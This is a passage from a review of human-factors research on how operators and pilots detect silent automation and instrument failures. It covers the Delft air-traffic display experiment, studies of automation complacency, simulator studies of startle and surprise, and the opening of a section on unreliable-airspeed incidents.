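Bijsterbosch, a master's student at Delft University of Technology, examined the same question in air traffic control, where a person has seconds or minutes to decide. Sixteen students and researchers from the aerospace faculty used a display called the solution space diagram. It shows the combinations of speed and heading available to a selected aircraft and shades those that would bring it within five nautical miles of another. Each neighbouring aircraft produces one shaded triangle that widens roughly in that neighbour's direction.

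Radar supplied the positions of the aircraft symbols on the main screen, while the computer drew the shaded zones from positions that the aircraft themselves broadcast. In the runs with a fault, one aircraft's broadcast placed it 7.5 nautical miles behind its true position, an error of a size found in field studies. Its zone therefore pointed to a spot where the radar showed nothing, and the diagram showed a gap where there was really a conflict. In each faulty run, three of the computer's four recommendations were to steer other aircraft into this false gap.

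The mismatch was harder to see when the aircraft was farther away. A position error at right angles to the line of sight rotates the zone by arctan(7.5/d), where d is the distance to the aircraft in nautical miles. The rotation is about 27 degrees at 15 miles but less than 9 degrees at 50 miles, and the screen was crowded. Bijsterbosch therefore kept the test conflicts within 50 miles.

Half the participants had a tool that highlighted an aircraft's zone when they pointed at the aircraft, and highlighted the aircraft responsible when they clicked on a zone. The other half had to match zones to aircraft by eye. All of them thought aloud, and the experimenters counted a fault as found only if the participant picked out the right aircraft. From what participants said, Bijsterbosch concluded that both groups could tell something was wrong, but that the group with the highlighting was better at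 identifying the aircraft. The difference was significant in both simple and complex traffic. When the Delft researchers reanalysed the experiment for publication, the difference was significant only in complex traffic, and only just (p = 0.046). The result is promising but uncertain, because each group had only eight people.

Identifying the fault did not clearly lead participants to act on it. They accepted many of the wrong recommendations, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how many they rejected. This was partly because the simulator let people steer an aircraft by hand only after they had responded to a recommendation about it. Some accepted advice just to get control and then did what they wanted. An acceptance might therefore mean that the participant had missed the fault or had a different plan.

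### Students, short training and repeated faults

None of these participants had the experience of an airline pilot or a plant operator. The juice factory students learned their task in a single session and risked only losing a round of a game. O'Hara and colleagues urge caution about the process-control studies for similar reasons: a few sensors represent the hundreds in a real plant, and the students are still developing their strategies. Professionals know far more about how their readings should fit together, which should help them spot a bad one. But they have also relied on their usual displays for much longer, which might make switching harder. Youmans and Ohlsson's results can't settle this, because they gave students extra time on the simulation in only one experiment and combined it with the worksheet and an experimenter's help.

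The simplicity of the juice factory is also its main strength. Each student practised with a randomly assigned display and was told to use the backup, which was always correct and in plain view, if they had trouble. When an aircrew fails to use a working standby instrument, an investigator has to consider workload, fear and many misleading alarms as possible causes. The students faced none of these and still failed, which is good evidence that a correct backup and a decisive cue are not enough by themselves.

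Repeated faults make the experiments less like real operations. In the juice factory, the fault returned at about the same point in every round, and a student who overheated the tank found out within minutes. This should have made the fault easier to learn about than almost any real one. The later rounds therefore show how slowly people learned under favorable conditions, and only the first resembles encountering a fault once. The Delft participants knew that position errors could occur and had already seen two in training, so they were looking for a known kind of fault. Some who met faults in their earliest runs became reluctant to accept the computer's advice even when it was sound. Frequent faults had made them suspicious, but operators whose equipment almost never fails have little reason to be.

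## Laboratory experiments on watching reliable automation for a rare failure

A second line of experiments tests how equipment that almost never fails affects the attention of the people watching it. Participants supervise an automatic system that occasionally fails without an alarm, and the experimenters record how many failures the participants notice and how quickly. The earliest of these experiments tested whether people notice more failures when they do the job by hand.

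### Controlling by hand or watching an autopilot

If people notice faults more easily when they control a system by hand, designers have a reason to automate less. The first comparisons of controlling and watching gave opposite results. *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload* (Wickens and Kessel, 1977) describes an experiment by Laurence Young in which people who only watched a system took two to five times as long to notice a sudden change in how it responded as those who were controlling it.

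Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, found that pilots noticed a failure significantly faster when the autopilot was flying the affected axis than when they were flying it by hand. Fifteen professional pilots made simulated landing approaches with no visibility, with the autopilot controlling both the lateral and longitudinal axes, only one of them, or neither. According to Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of this research, the pilots missed failures only in axes they were flying by hand. Watching the autopilot was also less work, but workload did not fully explain the result, because detection times did not rise steadily with it.

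Wickens and Kessel tried to find out why the answers differed. Five student pilots used a stick to keep a cursor on a moving target, or watched an autopilot do it. Normally, holding the stick in one position moved the cursor at a fairly steady speed. After a failure, it made the cursor keep accelerating, so the cursor was harder to stop on the target. The experimenters tuned the autopilot to make errors as large as each student's own. Students had six seconds after a failure to notice the change and pull a trigger.

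Students reacted considerably faster when they were controlling, but they also missed more failures. The five students reported an average of 48% of failures when controlling and 69% when watching, with no other task to do. They gave false alarms in 12% and 14%, respectively, of the six-second intervals without a failure. Hand control was therefore better when a fault needed a response within two or three seconds, and watching was better when a late response was still useful.

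Wickens and Kessel attribute the difference to what a person can sense in each role. After a failure, a student controlling the cursor moved the stick faster to compensate and could feel the change. Detections built up quickly for a little over a second and then more slowly. But compensating also reduced the error on the screen, which removed some of the visible evidence. The autopilot did not adapt, so its error grew and gave the watcher a stronger visual cue. In Ephrath's experiments the failure was a gradual push off course, which a pilot could correct without changing the way he flew. He would have felt little difference in the controls, and his corrections would have hidden the drift.

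The same five students had done both jobs, so what they learned from controlling might have helped them monitor. Kessel and Wickens, in *The Internal Model*, therefore used separate groups and trained them for three days before changing the roles of some. Controllers were now faster and more accurate than monitors, and the gap on a score combining speed and accuracy was about five times as large as before. People who had controlled first became better monitors than those who had never controlled. Three earlier days of monitoring gave no such benefit, and did not reliably improve later control either. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, report 18 participants in total, so each of the three groups was very small.

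The explanation based on feel has had mixed support. Gawron describes a follow-up in which Kessel and Wickens removed the stick's resistance, expecting detection to get worse, but it did not. People could still feel where their hands were, so the result is evidence against force as the main cue but does not rule out movement. In another experiment, mental arithmetic made people who were monitoring worse at detecting failures, and a second tracking task made people who were controlling worse, which suggests that the two groups relied on different abilities. As a compromise, William Rouse proposed in 1981 that controlling helps only if it supplies cues to the failure and leaves the person enough spare attention to use them.

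Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, put 20 professional pilots in a moving simulator of a small twin-engined aircraft. Each pilot faced two gradual problems, once in manual flight and once on autopilot. When an engine slowly lost power, the average detection time was about 20 seconds in both modes. On autopilot, 13 pilots noticed it first from an engine gauge, while in manual flight 13 noticed it from the aircraft's motion.

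Ice on the aircraft produced no obvious display indication. Pilots noticed it after 70 seconds on average in manual flight and 78 on autopilot, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). On autopilot, eight of the 20 pilots noticed only when the aircraft began to stall. The autopilot had been moving the control column forward to compensate, but six of those eight did not have their hands on it. Only two of the 13 pilots who were holding the column noticed that late. Pilots chose whether to hold it, so the more attentive ones may have been more likely to do so. Even in manual flight, two pilots corrected for the ice, apparently without realising it, until the aircraft stalled.

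A false instrument reading is harder to detect by feel than ice. If only the airspeed display is wrong, the aircraft handles normally, so the pilot feels nothing unusual until the pilot or autopilot starts to follow the false speed. Van den Eijkel and colleagues included a blocked pitot tube on autopilot and a blocked static tube in manual flight, but only as distractions between the scenarios they compared.

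The form of a failure can strongly affect whether, and how quickly, someone who is only watching notices it. In a 1968 simulator study by Vreuls and others, summarised by Gawron, pilots on final approach missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot went dead, but only 5 of 216 in which it slowly steered the aircraft away. Without a caution light, they took an average of 16 seconds to notice the first kind and 7 seconds to notice the second. Some then blamed or disconnected the wrong axis. In another study, two pilots received false glide slope or airspeed readings during automatic landings and noticed the larger errors sooner. Beringer and Harris tested 24 pilots, who responded within five seconds to a sudden roll caused by the autopilot. They took between 13 seconds and more than four minutes to respond to a slow drift in the attitude indicator, the instrument that shows whether the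 wings and nose are level.

### Three tasks and a green light

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults three jobs on one screen. Participants used a joystick to keep a symbol centred, pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and supervised four temperature and pressure gauges. The first two jobs were always manual, while a computer managed the gauges.

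In every ten-minute block, 16 malfunctions moved a gauge's pointer off-centre. The computer usually lit a red warning and corrected the fault in four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had to notice the off-centre pointer and press the right key. A correct key press returned the pointer to the centre immediately, and an unnoticed failure cleared after ten seconds. A missed malfunction was therefore somewhat like a disagreement between two channels, because the pointer showed a fault while the light indicated normal operation.

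One group worked with a computer of constant reliability. It detected 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block (87.5%) for half of the group and 9 of the 16 (56.25%) for the other half. A second group's computer alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The experimenters predicted that constant reliability would lead to complacency, meaning that people would form a fixed idea of the computer early on and stop questioning it. They told all participants to concentrate on the two manual tasks, but also that the computer was not completely reliable and that participants must catch any malfunctions it missed.

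In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported two experiments with 40 participants in all. The groups with constant and variable automation reliability did not differ significantly over the first ten minutes. In every later block, the variable-reliability group detected significantly more failures. After the fourth block it was catching over 80% of them, while the constant-reliability group's detection rate stayed low. Parasuraman and colleagues put the onset of the difference at about 20 minutes under automation. When watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

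That last result rules out the idea that the failures were too hard to see, but it doesn't show that people were too busy. Gawron reports a later summary of this work in which people doing all three tasks by hand detected 70% of the malfunctions, while people whose gauges were automated detected less than 40% despite having less to do. Pilots did somewhat better with the automation, but still detected less than 60%. Signal frequency may explain some of the difference, because someone doing the whole job by hand meets every malfunction, and frequent signals help to keep people alert. In the 1992 experiment, though, people who had to catch seven failures in each block did not do significantly better than people who had to catch two.

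For the last 20 minutes of the final session, Parasuraman and colleagues turned off the computer's monitoring, leaving all 16 malfunctions in each block to the human. The constant group improved but never reached the variable group's level. An operator may therefore keep relying on an automatic monitor for some time after it has stopped working. In a related experiment by Victor Riley, reviewed in Gawron's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2019), a third of the pilots kept using an automatic aid throughout the period when it was failing.

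### One failure instead of many

Even the more reliable computer in these experiments left the human two failures every ten minutes, or 12 an hour. An instrument that fails once in 10,000 hours fails 120,000 times less often. Real operators might do much worse than the people in the experiments, because frequent failures may have kept those people suspicious, as they did some of the Delft participants. But professionals who know their equipment and the consequences of a failure might do better.

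In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested people with automation that failed only once in a 30-minute session, either near the beginning or near the end. People who also had manual tasks were less likely to catch the failure when it came late. Their monitoring therefore deteriorated within half an hour, even though no earlier failure had taught them what to expect.

Showing each participant a single failure is closer to real life, but it yields little data. Each person provides only one result, caught or missed, because the first failure warns them to expect another. If 10 of 20 people catch the failure, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 27% and 73%. Comparing early failures with late ones, or one kind of task with another, takes a separate group for each combination, so these experiments are better at showing that many people miss a failure than at measuring how many.

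Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, studied how monitoring changes as people get used to a system. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures, and the researchers tested whether they could detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Monitoring got worse as participants gained experience with the system, and it was worse when the displays demanded more thought. Higher reliability went with more trust and poorer monitoring.

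In these experiments, practice with a working system seems to have hurt detection more than it helped. Practice teaches people how the system looks when it works, which should make a departure easier to recognise, but it also teaches them that checking finds nothing. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, a dissertation with a very similar pair of experiments, found that people who reported more trust and confidence in automation, and more frequent use of it, were poorer monitors overall. This is a correlation, and poor monitoring could also produce trust, because people who check less see fewer failures and so have less reason to lose trust.

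Three laboratory sessions are very short compared with a career, so the decline between them can't be extended in a straight line to a pilot with 10,000 hours, who also has training and procedures that prompt particular checks. But the single-failure experiments show that the poor results of 1992 and 1993 did not depend on unrealistically frequent failures.

### Displays of unequal reliability

A single automatic monitor covered all the gauges in the 1992 experiment. On a real panel, some equipment fails more often than the rest, and a well-informed operator would look at it more often. *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people do this. Ninety-six participants supervised three automated displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%, under high and low workload, while a camera tracked their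 eyes.

Participants divided their attention almost equally among the three displays throughout the experiment. If the displays made decisions equally often, the least reliable was wrong six times as often as the most reliable. If a fault lasts until someone notices it and does equal harm on each display, the square-root rule for sampling calls for looking at the least reliable display about 2.4 times as often as the most reliable. Participants also detected failures about equally well on all three displays, though less well under high workload.

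Foroughi and colleagues take this as support for system-wide trust, in which people form one opinion of the whole set of automation instead of a separate opinion of each part. Participants looked no more at the display that most needed checking than at the others, which is indirect evidence for such trust. They could also have done this out of a habit of scanning from one display to the next, or because they had not learned which display was worst.

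With redundant instruments, system-wide trust could lead a crew to trust a channel with a history of trouble as much as the others because the aircraft as a whole is reliable. After a fault, it could also lead them to distrust channels that are still correct, as the Birgenair captain did when he decided that both airspeed displays were wrong. The 2019 experiment did not test this second possibility, and the captain's remark during the emergency could have had many causes.

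The kind of error mattered more than the display's reliability. Participants failed to notice the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, probably because an alarm directs people to something they can check, while a miss leaves them to find the problem without any prompt. Silent faults resemble misses, so people are probably prone to overlook them too.

### How often should they have looked?

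Moray objected to calling these results complacency. Complacency here means checking reliable automation less often than a stated standard requires, and a missed failure does not show that someone did this. A person who checks as often as is sensible will still miss a fault that appears and disappears between two checks. To show complacency, an experimenter must first state how often the person should have checked and then measure how often they did. Early experiments mostly counted missed failures and inferred from them how often people had checked.

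The failures in the 1992 experiment lasted ten seconds. If one look takes in all four gauges and always reveals a failure that is present, a person would catch every failure by looking every ten seconds, but only a third of them by looking every 30 seconds. Whether looking every 30 seconds is too infrequent depends on how likely each look is to reveal a failure. The table gives that probability for a single look made at least ten seconds after the previous one.

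| Failures left to the human | Looks that find one |
|---|---|
| 16 in ten minutes (computer's monitoring off) | 1 in 4 |
| 7 in ten minutes (56.25% reliable) | 1 in 9 |
| 2 in ten minutes (87.5% reliable) | 1 in 30 |
| 1 in 30 minutes | 1 in 180 |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 1 in 3.6 million |

With the more reliable computer, a person had to look away from two manual tasks 30 times to find one failure. Participants were told to concentrate on those tasks and also to catch whatever the computer missed, but not how many seconds of poor tracking to accept in order to catch one failure, so the right number of looks can't be calculated. The table also shows that making failures rarer weakens one objection but strengthens the other. A single failure in half an hour is more realistic than two in ten minutes, but it gives a sensible person less reason to look.

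Parasuraman and Manzey replied in a 2010 review, accepting that complacency has to be judged against a standard. By their definition, a person is complacent when they supervise an automatic system, check it less often than some standard or optimal rate, and perform observably worse as a result. In some of the experiments they cited as meeting this requirement, an automatic aid diagnoses faults in a simulated plant, and the experimenter knows which readings a person must open to verify each diagnosis. Anyone who accepts a diagnosis without opening all of them has not verified it, so the experimenter does not need to estimate the best sampling rate. People who followed a wrong diagnosis had generally checked less than the standard required.

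This answer is good for diagnostic aids but less complete for the gauges. Opening every reading is a standard for certainty, and a person with other work to do may reasonably accept less. Eye-tracking helps by measuring looks directly, but researchers still need something to compare the number of looks with.

The 1992 results give some evidence against the idea that everyone was looking at a sensible rate. The constant and variable groups had the same average number of failures to catch, the same instructions and the same manual tasks. The variable group caught far more failures, yet its tracking and fuel management were not significantly worse. If looking more often interfered so little with the manual tasks, the constant group should have done it. With only 12 people in each group, a small effect on those tasks could have gone undetected. Looking more often may also make sense when reliability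 keeps changing, since each look also gives information about the computer. But that reason is weaker once the computer's monitoring has been turned off and a look has about a one-in-four chance of finding a failure, and the constant group still caught fewer failures then.

The similar results with the more and less reliable computers are harder to interpret. People may have ignored the difference between two failures and seven because they were not weighing the trade-offs at all. But ignoring it could also have been reasonable, since the best strategy did not depend on the automation's reliability in the sampling model of a similar multi-task simulation discussed earlier. If that finding applies here, though, the constant and variable groups also had the same best strategy, and their detection rates differed so much that they probably were not both following it.

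Gawron describes a study by Prinzel and others in which 40 undergraduates filled in a questionnaire on their attitudes to automation and then did the same combination of tracking, fuel management and monitoring. Those who scored above the median for complacency did worse at monitoring. They also tracked worse, although they should have tracked better if they had been deliberately saving their attention for the manual work. They were more prone to boredom, and their complacency scores correlated at about 0.7 with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses such as failing to notice road signs. These students, at least, seem to have missed failures more because they generally had trouble keeping their minds on the task than because they made a calculated decision to trust the machine.

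## Flight simulator experiments on surprise

In the laboratory monitoring experiments, little on the screens could have alarmed participants, and most had no professional training to draw on. In flight simulators, researchers can give qualified pilots an emergency they have practised and vary how closely it matches what the pilots expect at that moment. A theory of what should happen next guides much of this work.

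### From mismatch to a new explanation

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck*, combined research on startle, surprise and decision-making into one conceptual model. The model begins with a cycle that runs continuously in normal flight, in which the pilot perceives something, judges what it means, acts, and perceives the result. The judging can be fast and automatic or slow and effortful.

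The pilot's current explanation of the situation, which Landman and colleagues call a frame, influences the whole cycle. A frame is a structure in memory, built from experience, that links separate observations and includes what should happen next and what to do about it. A pilot who believes the aircraft is in a normal climb expects a steady airspeed and looks mainly at the instruments that matter in a climb.

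Observations that fit the frame strengthen it. An observation that does not fit causes surprise only if the mismatch exceeds a threshold. Pilots can therefore miss a faint sign of something they consider unlikely, and the signs of a silent fault are usually of this kind.

A surprised pilot then has to make sense of the mismatch. Suppose the airspeed display starts to climb for no obvious reason. The pilot may decide that he misread it and keep his old explanation. He may extend that explanation, perhaps by assuming that the wind has changed. Or he may replace it with a new one, in which the display is wrong. Only the last of these is reframing. In the model, it requires crossing a second threshold, because people tend to avoid changing an explanation completely when a smaller adjustment seems to be enough. A pilot who has given up one explanation without finding another is in a particularly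 bad position, and can only react to events one at a time.

In the model, startle is separate from surprise. A loud bang can raise stress even if the pilot knows what made the noise. Surprise can also raise stress when the pilot's workload increases just as they realise that their current explanation of events has failed.

Stress makes reframing harder. It draws attention to whatever looks threatening and away from the pilot's goals, and it makes irrelevant information harder to ignore and relationships between pieces of information harder to see. Identifying a faulty channel depends on seeing how one reading relates to another. People under stress also prefer familiar explanations. Landman and colleagues suggest this preference may have led the crew of Air France 447 to fear they were flying too fast when their aircraft had stalled.

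A recent event can have a similar effect without obvious panic. Landman (2019), in *Managing Startle and Surprise in the Cockpit*, illustrates the model with a 2013 incident near Brisbane. A Boeing 737 climbed unexpectedly because the crew had earlier selected an autopilot mode by mistake. When they noticed, they disconnected the autopilot. The aircraft later rolled left because of a leftover rudder deflection, but the crew blamed the autopilot again and took 80 seconds to realise that it was off.

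Landman also tested whether a false expectation can change how people read a working instrument. Landman misled non-pilots about which way their aircraft was banked, in a simulator and in a real aircraft, and then had them level the wings using the artificial horizon. Some misread the display and rolled the wrong way, and some took a considerable time to correct the error. Landman argues that the wrong responses came too quickly for startle or surprise to have overwhelmed the participants first, and attributes them to the expectation itself. Pilots have far more practice with the instrument, so they may make the error less often, but the experiments show that people can keep a false belief even with an accurate display in plain view.

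The model is hard to refute because its thresholds have no numerical values and nobody can observe a pilot's frame directly. A fast response can be attributed to a low threshold and a slow one to a high threshold. The model does, however, predict that a practised response will get worse when the pilot expects something else.

### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

In 2013, Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a flight simulator. The emergencies were an engine failure on takeoff, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, all 18 responded correctly when the emergencies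 matched their training, but they frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways.

Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023), in *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*, report that pilots responded more slowly and less often correctly to the surprising versions. Landman adds that a few pilots responded exceptionally late, so an average would understate the problem.

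The pilots scored perfectly when the emergency took its familiar form, so a lack of skill probably does not explain their errors. Geven attributes the errors to routine drills, which give pilots no practice in recognizing an emergency because they know which one is coming and when. But the unfamiliar emergencies in the experiment were unexpected and also showed different signs from those in the drills, so the errors could come from surprise or from pilots never having learned what the emergency looks like in that setting. Casner and his colleagues also did not report checking how surprised the pilots were.

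The American study *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training* had the opposite weakness. Its pilots confirmed that they were highly surprised, but it had no comparison condition. The researchers led airline pilots to expect a different event, then stalled the aircraft with a sudden tailwind on final approach. Fewer than a quarter of the pilots strictly followed the recovery procedure they had been briefed on. Without an expected stall for comparison, that figure could reflect surprise, a difficult scenario or a strict scoring rule.

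### The same stall, expected and unexpected

*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, a second 2017 paper by Landman, Groen and colleagues from the group behind the model, compared pilots' recoveries from expected and unexpected stalls. Twenty airline pilots, averaging almost 7,000 flying hours, first had a briefing on stall recovery and practised eight recoveries from stalls and unusual attitudes. They repeated the last one until they could push the nose down fast enough. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, once expecting it and once not, and half had the expected one first. A tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the simulator trimmed the nose up without the pilots' knowledge.

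Before the expected stall, the experimenters told the pilot that it would happen when the aircraft crossed a landmark. Before the unexpected stall, they said they were starting a new part of the experiment on spatial disorientation and asked the pilot to pay attention to how a climb felt. Just as the stall began, they asked for a sickness rating on a scale mounted beside the throttles, so the pilot was looking away from the instruments.

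On average, pilots made their first significant control input 2.02 seconds after the tailwind began when they expected the stall, and 4.12 seconds after it began when they did not. All 20 pilots recovered safely in both conditions, but how well they followed the procedure differed between the two.

| Step in the recovery | Expected stall | Unexpected stall |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
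| Pushed the nose down first, without strong roll or rudder inputs | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pushed enough to stop the stall warning and keep it from returning | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the pitch trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

No pilot followed more of the steps when surprised, and 14 of the 20 followed fewer. This is strong evidence that something about the unexpected condition hurt performance, even minutes after practice. It is harder to say how much of the effect was due to reframing. The sickness scale must account for part of the two-second delay, since a pilot cannot react to an instrument he is not looking at. The delay may also have caused some of the procedural errors. One wing was set to drop if the pilot did not stop the stall, so a pilot who reacted late would have faced a steeper bank and had more reason to roll level before pushing the nose down.

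The pilots' own ratings also leave it unclear whether they had to reframe the situation. On scales from 0 to 10, surprise rose from 1.4 to 8.4 and startle from 1.2 to 4.3, while anxiety did not change significantly. The question closest to reframing was whether they had immediately known how to respond. Confusion on that measure rose only from 2.8 to 3.5, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. One pilot said that he had a different mental image of the task and "had to switch", which fits the model. Others may have known what was happening almost at once but started their response late and carried out the steps out of order.

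Diarra and colleagues describe an experiment by Kinney and O'Hare with 22 pilots, in which 45.5% of those who met an unexpected engine failure crashed or tried to land on water. Nobody crashed when the failure was expected. Pilots also scanned their instruments less after the unexpected failure, which is worrying for redundant displays because a pilot has to look at both to compare them.

Wayne Martin and colleagues focused on startle, sounding a cargo fire bell and then a loud bang while 18 pilots were approaching a runway they could not see. About a third of the pilots broke off the approach late, and some continued an unstable approach. The pilots flew the comparison approach without the noises afterwards, so practice may explain some of the difference.

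In all these experiments, the emergency was real within the simulation and the warnings were accurate. The pilots had to recognise an event and respond to it. With a false instrument reading, pilots also have to work out what to believe.

### Unreliable airspeed without an alarm

Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Test Pilot and Airline Pilot Differences in Facing Unexpected Events*, tested 16 pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator. Eight were test pilots, who fly new or modified aircraft to the edge of their limits, and eight were airline pilots. All had been A320 captains. In one scenario, the pitot probes became blocked as the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet. No alarm sounded, so the pilot had to notice that the displayed airspeed did not fit the state of the aircraft, adjust the thrust, level off, then continue the climb using the nose attitudes in the manual.

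The time from the blockage until the pilot levelled the aircraft averaged 23.38 seconds for test pilots and 42.63 seconds for airline pilots. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but with groups this small, its true size could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 26 seconds.

The difference between the test pilots and the airline pilots disappeared when an alarm signalled the problem. After a visual and spoken wind shear warning, the test pilots took 3.96 seconds to push the throttles forward and the airline pilots took 4.05. A jammed stabiliser, the movable tail surface that trims the aircraft, also set off a warning, and the averages were 5.54 and 4.86 seconds, which did not differ significantly. The airline pilots were therefore slower when they had to find the fault themselves and decide what to do about it, not in general.

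The airspeed times are longer than detection times because they also include deciding on a response and carrying it out, and levelling an airliner takes longer than pressing a switch. A pilot who noticed the fault early but kept climbing while checking other instruments would have counted as slow.

The evidence also took time to appear. If the blockage sealed the pressure in the probes, the display would still have been correct at first. In an aircraft climbing at 3,000 feet a minute with a true reading of 250 knots, the falling static pressure would make the display read about 9 knots too high after five seconds and 17 knots too high after ten. The error would be nearly 40 knots by 23 seconds and about 65 by 43 seconds. Under these assumptions, even an ideal observer could have done little in the first few seconds, and the airline pilots let the error grow much larger than the test pilots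 did.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the test pilots' advantage to their regular work with unstable aircraft and hidden faults. That is plausible, but the test pilots also averaged about 10,700 flying hours, compared with 7,300 for the other pilots. People who notice odd readings quickly may also be more likely to become test pilots.

The scenario also differs from the one at Puerto Plata. Zheng and colleagues describe a "total pitot blockage" and do not say whether any airspeed display stayed correct. If all the displays failed together, comparing them would have been useless, and the pilots would have had to rely on indirect cues such as attitude and thrust. The experiment would then measure how well people handle a common-mode failure, not whether they can pick out one faulty channel from several.

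### Startle, surprise and a list of numbers

Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to separate the effects of startle and surprise. Twenty-six professional pilots each flew eight short scenarios alone in a moving simulator of a light twin-engined aircraft. Two scenarios were normal. The other six involved an engine failure, a flap that stuck on one side, shifting cargo, a lightning strike, a primary display that went blank, and a false stall warning after a bird strike.

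While flying, the pilots heard a number every 2.5 seconds and clicked a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. A pilot busy with an emergency should have less mental capacity left for this task and respond more slowly. Chen and colleagues measured responses to the ten numbers after each event, a period of 28 seconds, and afterwards asked the pilots to rate how startled and how surprised they had been on scales from 1 to 5.

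Responses were 49 milliseconds slower for each extra point of startle, after adjusting for surprise, the scenario and general differences between pilots. Surprise was not significantly linked to speed, and neither rating was significantly linked to accuracy. The startle effect was modest, since going from the bottom of the scale to the top would add about 200 milliseconds. The engine failure, which the pilots had to counter by hand, added 257 milliseconds compared with a normal takeoff.

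Chen and colleagues had expected surprise to slow the pilots too, because making sense of an unexpected event takes effort. The result is only weak evidence against that part of the model, because the analysis adjusted for differences between scenarios. It therefore tested whether pilots who were more surprised than others by the same event were also slower. If an event surprised nearly everyone and slowed nearly everyone, the analysis would have attributed the slowing to the scenario rather than to surprise.

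Responses were slower in the more surprising scenarios, with a correlation of 0.718. With only eight data points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from nearly zero to 0.94. The more surprising scenarios were also more startling, and some required hand flying, so the correlation can't show that surprise caused the slower responses.

A more basic problem with using response times to study reframing is that they measure spare capacity, and a pilot can have plenty of it while believing something false. A pilot who has accepted a wrong airspeed as correct has nothing to work out and may respond quickly. One who has noticed the disagreement and is working through it may respond more slowly, despite being much closer to the right answer. Slow responses could therefore indicate either good monitoring or confusion.

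The faulty display and false warning scenarios also required little reframing. A blank display is obviously broken, and a working backup was available. Pilots rated the event high on surprise and fairly low on startle, and its effect on the number task soon faded. The false stall warning came closer to an identification problem, because an alarm and a shaking control column contradicted an otherwise normal climb. Pilots rated it high on both scales, and its effect lasted longer, though the continuous noise alone may have caused this. Chen and colleagues did not measure whether or when each pilot worked out that the warning was false.

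The researchers suggest that their events may have been too simple to produce much variation in reframing effort, so the result and the model can both be right. The experiment supports the claim that startle briefly interferes with thinking, but gives no reason to believe that surprise alone has a comparable immediate effect. It leaves open whether surprise makes a faulty channel harder to identify. To test that, an experimenter would have to record when the pilot stops relying on the false reading.

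More experienced pilots slowed down less on the number task, with a correlation of about −0.6 between flying hours and slowing. In laboratory studies, practice with reliable automation seemed to make people worse at monitoring. Both findings can hold because experience may help people handle an event once it has happened without helping them notice a rare fault.

### What a simulator can establish

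Pilots come to a simulator expecting something to go wrong. Zheng and colleagues told their pilots to deal with unexpected events, and six of Chen and colleagues' eight scenarios were abnormal. In signal detection theory, this expectation should lower the criterion, so pilots report or act on weaker evidence than they would on an ordinary flight. Detection is therefore likely to be better in a simulator than in service. The stall experiment shows that a cover story can produce real surprise, but it works only once per pilot, and the distraction that made the story convincing also made the delay harder to interpret.

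Danger is harder to reproduce in a simulator. Chen and colleagues think their pilots were less startled than they would have been in a real emergency, because they knew that nothing could hurt them. If stress hampers reframing as much as the model implies, simulators will tend to understate the difficulty. Other features have the opposite effect. Pilots in the stall and number experiments flew alone in unfamiliar simulated aircraft, whereas an airline captain has a colleague who may be looking at a correct display. Landman's thesis therefore uses the experiments to compare conditions, not to measure how well pilots perform in absolute terms. The counts of 16 and 6 pilots who pushed the nose down first are good evidence of a difference between conditions, but not a reliable basis for estimating that 30% of airline pilots would do so in flight.

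Very few of these experiments show pilots one wrong display beside a correct one and record which they trust. Landman's trial of COOL, a short checklist for surprised pilots, comes closer because it included a drifting airspeed reading, but it was designed to test the checklist.

A direct experiment would need many more pilots than the experiments described here, the largest of which had 26 in total. If each pilot meets the fault only once, and 80% identify the bad display in one condition and 60% in another, researchers would need about 80 pilots in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

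## Accident and incident records of faulty instruments

Accident and incident records cover faults that crews faced unexpectedly and in real danger, which no simulator can reproduce. But nobody chose the cases for comparison. A fault usually enters the record because an aircraft was damaged or nearly lost, or because a crew thought the event worth reporting.

### Thirty-one crews with false airspeed

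In 2012, an MIT researcher and a Boeing engineer classified 31 accidents and serious incidents in which the displayed airspeed was unreliable. For each event, they asked whether the crew noticed an anomaly (detection), grasped what it implied (understanding), put it ahead of other failure indications (prioritization), chose the right actions (action selection) and carried them out properly (execution). Understanding includes more than identifying the faulty display, because a crew may know which display is wrong without knowing what else in the aircraft uses the same data.

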